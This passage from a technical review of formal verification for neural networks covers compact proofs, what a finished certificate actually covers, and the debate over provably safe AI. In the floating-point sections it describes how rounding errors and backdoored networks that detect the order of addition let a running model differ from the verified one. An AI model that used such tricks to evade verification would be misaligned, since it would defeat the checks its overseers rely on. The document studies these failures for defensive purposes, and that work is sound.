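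The last two rows differ in how they treat a variable that appears in two terms. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of y + g(y, z), where g(y, z) = −y + 0.1z and both variables are 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0. Minimising the terms separately gives 0 − 1 = −1, because y takes a different value in each. Strong sufficiency involves the same loss of precision. If the average of g over z, which is −y + 0.05, is first moved into the first term, the y cancels. The two minima are then 0.05 and −0.05, which sum to 0. A researcher who knows which parts of the model barely vary can work out what to move.

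These results support the idea that understanding shortens proofs. For proofs of the same length, the bound also tended to be tighter when the model fitted the explanation more closely. But the parts that nobody understands weaken the guarantees that short proofs can give. One simple pattern, about 600 times stronger than the next, makes up almost all of the table of attention scores. The table is the product of four matrices, each a simple pattern plus some noise. The noise hardly matters in the real model, but a proof that doesn't multiply the matrices out has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

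### From toy models towards automatic proofs

Later work has used compact proofs to decide between competing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that combine two permutations of five objects, a task for which two research groups had proposed different explanations. Neither explanation led to a useful bound. The paper's own explanation gave a proof three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the other 55%, the explanation or the proof must be incomplete.

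*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to an MLP layer. The layer adds numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, and its neurons approximate an integral by a sum. This interpretation gives a useful bound on the layer's output for all inputs, in time proportional to the number of parameters. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. The tightness of the bound measures the explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

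In all these cases, people had to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how a readable copy could supply the proof instead. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The proof bounds the error layer by layer. If a layer magnifies differences by at most a factor K, the error after it is at most K times the error before it, plus the error the crosscoder adds at that layer.

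This bound can grow quickly. With K = 2 and an error of 0.1 at each step, it reaches 102 after ten layers. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bound was informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

Part of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron, so the proof cannot treat them one at a time. To reduce these interactions, the researchers penalized them when training the crosscoder. They then tested the model's second layer by keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron. This preserved 63% of the full crosscoder's performance with the penalty and 10% without it.

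## Checking what a finished proof covers

A verifier proves one formula, for one region of inputs, under one set of rules for arithmetic. Anyone relying on the result should compare all three with the network in use, because a correct proof may not cover what they care about.

### Does the formula match the sentence?

Sun and colleagues concluded that lower skewness makes their network more likely to accept a banknote. This suggests a property worth proving: raising a note's skewness never turns a forged note genuine. If F is the network's output and x₂ the skewness, one formal version is

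for all x and x′ in the box from −1 to 1 that differ only in skewness, with x′₂ ≥ x₂: if F(x) < 0.5, then F(x′) < 0.5.

"Forged" describes the note itself in the sentence but the network's output in the formula, so the formula does not cover a forgery that the network already accepts. The two meanings agree on the 1,372 known notes, because the network classifies all of them correctly, but they may differ on the next forgery. A network that rejected every note would also satisfy the formula, and looking for useless networks like this is a quick way to find out what a formula leaves out.

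The formula also covers only increases in skewness. If low skewness helps a note to pass, a forger would try to lower it.

Most seriously, the proof holds the other inputs fixed. All the statistics come from the same picture, so a change in the printing usually alters several of them. Suppose the transformed picture had only four values, −1, 0, 0 and 1. Changing the 1 to a 2 raises the skewness from 0 to 0.65, but it also raises the variance from 0.5 to 1.19 and the kurtosis from 2 to 2.1. A proof about skewness alone might therefore cover only changes that no forger can make. A better query would let the other statistics vary too, within limits measured on pictures of altered notes.

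The verifier may also refute the formula, because the skewness curve in unit 1 falls a little before it rises. The counterexample might then be a combination of values that no banknote has.

### Does the region contain the inputs that will occur?

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained a digit classifier that a verifier certified as robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on 94.63% of the test images. These certificates cover a new image only if each of its pixels is within 0.1 of the same pixel in one of the certified images. The percentage estimates how often the verifier would certify a new image, but to find out whether it would certify a particular one, somebody has to run it again.

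Even harmless changes can fall outside the box the proof covers. Dimming a picture by 20% lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.8, twice the allowed change. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white.

The banknote property covers a much larger region, but new notes can still fall outside it. Sun and colleagues scaled the statistics to fit the known notes, so a new note might have a value of 1.1, above the region's limit of 1. The program that runs the network should check for this and pass such notes to a person. It could instead replace 1.1 with 1 to keep the input inside the region, but the network would then judge a slightly different note.

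### Does the computer calculate what the proof assumes?

Most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, a number has 24 binary digits of precision, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms, and software often reorders them to save time.

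Jia and Rinard showed that rounding errors can invalidate certificates for ordinary trained networks. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory, on networks that classify digits and small photographs. They first dimmed an image until the verifier only just certified it, then used the verifier to find the input in the box that came closest to changing the label. They then made tiny random changes to that input, staying inside the box, until rounding errors changed its label.

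The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images from each of two data sets on five implementations of the same network. Half of the attacks on the fastest but least precise GPU method succeeded, compared with about a fifth of the others. The attack used images chosen to be at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so these rates don't measure how often typical certificates fail.

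CROWN, a looser verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones. Its looseness acted as a safety margin. However, when Jia and Rinard were free to design the network, they could also fool CROWN by including a neuron that it proved was always off but that rounding errors could switch on.

Szász and colleagues made the running network differ from the proved one as much as they liked. They gave a digit classifier a few extra neurons, which calculate sums like the one above to detect how the computer adds. Depending on the result, the network behaves normally or changes its answers. The table shows the accuracy of one such network, with the same weights throughout.

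| Software and processor | One picture at a time | Ten pictures at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

All ten verifier set-ups that Szász and colleagues tested detected this backdoor, but six missed a harder one. All ten missed the hardest one and a backdoor triggered by a change between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. None of the eight environments triggered the hardest one, but the researchers argue that a sound verifier should still find it, because it is very difficult to list every order of addition that a computer might use.

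Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this problem, because the proof would still not account for the rounding in the network that actually runs. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds do cover the running network if the verifier and the computer use the same fixed order of operations, precision and rounding. Jia and Rinard instead suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, large enough that rounding to the nearest step removes all numerical error. A certificate should at least name the software, processor and number format it covers.

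If the builder is trustworthy and the margin is generous, ordinary rounding errors are usually harmless, but readable networks can magnify them. For example, a Gaussian-process curve through the control points (0, 0.5) and (0.001, 0.5005), with all kernel constants equal to 1 and no noise, has two bumps that almost cancel, with coefficients of about −500 and 500. Rounding either coefficient to 32 bits can move the curve by about 0.000015, roughly 500 times as much as rounding a number near 0.5. With a noise variance of 0.01, the coefficients shrink to 0.22 and 0.27. The two curves look almost the same between the control points, so a builder has to inspect the coefficients to notice the problem.

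### Did the solver finish?

While a mixed-integer solver searches for a network's largest output, it tracks the largest output found so far and an upper bound on all possible outputs. Suppose the query is whether the output stays below 1, and the solver runs out of time with a largest found output of 0.8 and an upper bound of 1.3. The correct result is "unknown", because the solver has not ruled out outputs between 1 and 1.3. Reporting 0.8 as the maximum would wrongly imply that the solver had proved no larger output exists.

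The same mistake can happen without a timeout, because solvers usually stop once the two numbers are close enough. If they are 0.99995 and 1.00005, the property seems to hold judging by the first, but only the second is a guarantee, and it is too high to prove the property.

Solvers also accept small violations of their constraints. In the ReLU encoding described earlier, a variable w must be 0 or 1, and the neuron's output is at most M · w. If the solver accepts w = 0.00001 as 0 and M is 1,000, a neuron that is off can still output 0.01. This can produce false counterexamples, so the auditor should run every counterexample through the deployed network. Choosing the smallest valid M for each neuron reduces the error.

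Leaving out timeouts can distort published success rates. If a verifier certifies 60 images, refutes 10 and runs out of time on 30, its success rate is 60%, or 86% if the timeouts are excluded. The timed-out cases are unlikely to be typical, because Jia and Rinard found that their solver often became extremely slow close to the point where robustness failed. Auditors should also ask about shortcuts inside the verifier, such as the omission of the grid correction from the published KAN ranges.

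### A readable last layer on an opaque network

Sun and colleagues suggest using their model as the final interpretation layer of a deep network. A proof about this layer starts from the features that the earlier layers compute, so it covers a change to the input image only if the resulting features stay inside the verified region.

Suppose a picture of a banknote has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. An opaque network turns the picture into one feature, h, and the readable layer computes the score h + 0.2. A score of at least 0.5 means "genuine". For one note, h is 0.4, and a verifier proves that the label stays "genuine" for every h from 0.3 to 0.5.

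Now suppose that, near this picture, brightening a single pixel by δ lowers h by 0.05δ. Brightening every pixel by 1/255, a single grey level and too little for anyone to notice, lowers h by

784 × 0.05 / 255 = 0.154.

The feature drops to 0.246, outside the verified box, and the score drops to 0.446, so the system rejects the note. The proof about the last layer is still correct.

To make a claim about pixels, the verifier also has to bound the opaque network. That is easy in this example because the feature depends linearly on the pixels. h stays in the box as long as at most 510 pixels change by one grey level each. For a real deep network, the bounds may be too loose to be useful, and the readable layer does not tighten them.

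A proof that covers every value the features can take is more useful. If the opaque network always produces features between −1 and 1, and the readable layer is monotone over that whole box, the result applies to every picture. But it is still a result about the features, whatever they are called. If one is named "watermark visible", proving that raising it never causes a rejection does not show that it responds to watermarks. If the opaque network discards the watermark altogether, nobody can state a property involving watermarks in terms of the last layer's inputs, much as a replacement network may lack a feature that an auditor needs.

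The original banknote classifier's four image statistics come from a fixed formula rather than a trained network, so a verifier could in principle include that formula in the query.

### How much can proof promise for AI safety?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of AI systems more capable than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They propose hardware that runs only programs accompanied by a proof that they meet a specification. Checking such a proof takes little computation and does not require trust in the AI that wrote it. People would stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

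They expect most of these programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, because language models look too messy inside to verify. AI would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code. Researchers follow the same plan on a tiny scale when they replace the curves of a small KAN with formulas and verify the result.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds a world model, which is a mathematical description of what the system's outputs cause. The proofs in earlier sections did not need one because they covered only properties of the network, such as "the output stays below 1". A verifier needs one to prove a claim about the world, such as "nobody gets hurt", and the guarantee can then be only as reliable as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality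 for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone can build adequate models for the threats that matter most. Engineers used formal verification on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this didn't guarantee anything about the landing. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people seems to require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson adds that a buyer can't easily confirm that a machine matches the one described in its proof. The backdoored networks of Szász and colleagues are an example, since moving the same weights to another computer was enough to change their behavior.

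Defenders of the approach reply that it can work without perfect prediction. Martinez Suñe objects to Dickson's description of the goal as a failure rate of 0%, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model needs to be correct but not exact. For example, a model that only guarantees a temperature below 50 degrees may be enough to prove a machine safe. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could let the virus into a human cell, which would not require simulating a whole body.

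Using a cautious model is a reasonable answer to the demand for exact simulation, but like interval bounds, it rejects many safe cases. Ammann acknowledges that the virus test would also block some useful gene therapies. The test also doesn't cover every kind of harm. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence into human cells, which a test for whether a virus can enter cells by itself would not detect.

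In the discussion of Ammann's post, Omohundro agrees that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. Omohundro instead proposes a gatekeeper, a simple program that lets an AI system act only if the system supplies a valid proof that the action meets the specification. For a DNA synthesis machine, the gatekeeper would allow only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. This is much easier to verify, but the proof shows only that a sequence is on the list, and the board must judge whether the listed sequences are safe.

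Hatfield-Dodds supports formally verified software but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal verification is no substitute for work on AI safety. In the discussion of Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and objected that its advocates discuss well-understood, closed systems when arguing that it is feasible, but general AI when arguing that it is needed. Another participant replied that the 2024 paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way to test the idea. Ammann recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

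AI systems have become far better at finding proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted. Ammann reported that their success rate on miniF2F, a test of formal theorem proving, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year, and they have improved further since. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help as much with models and specifications, so this progress removes one obstacle without resolving that doubt. Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a demonstration project. A convincing one would need a machine acting in the physical world, a published specification, and a failure rate that stays below the proved limit.
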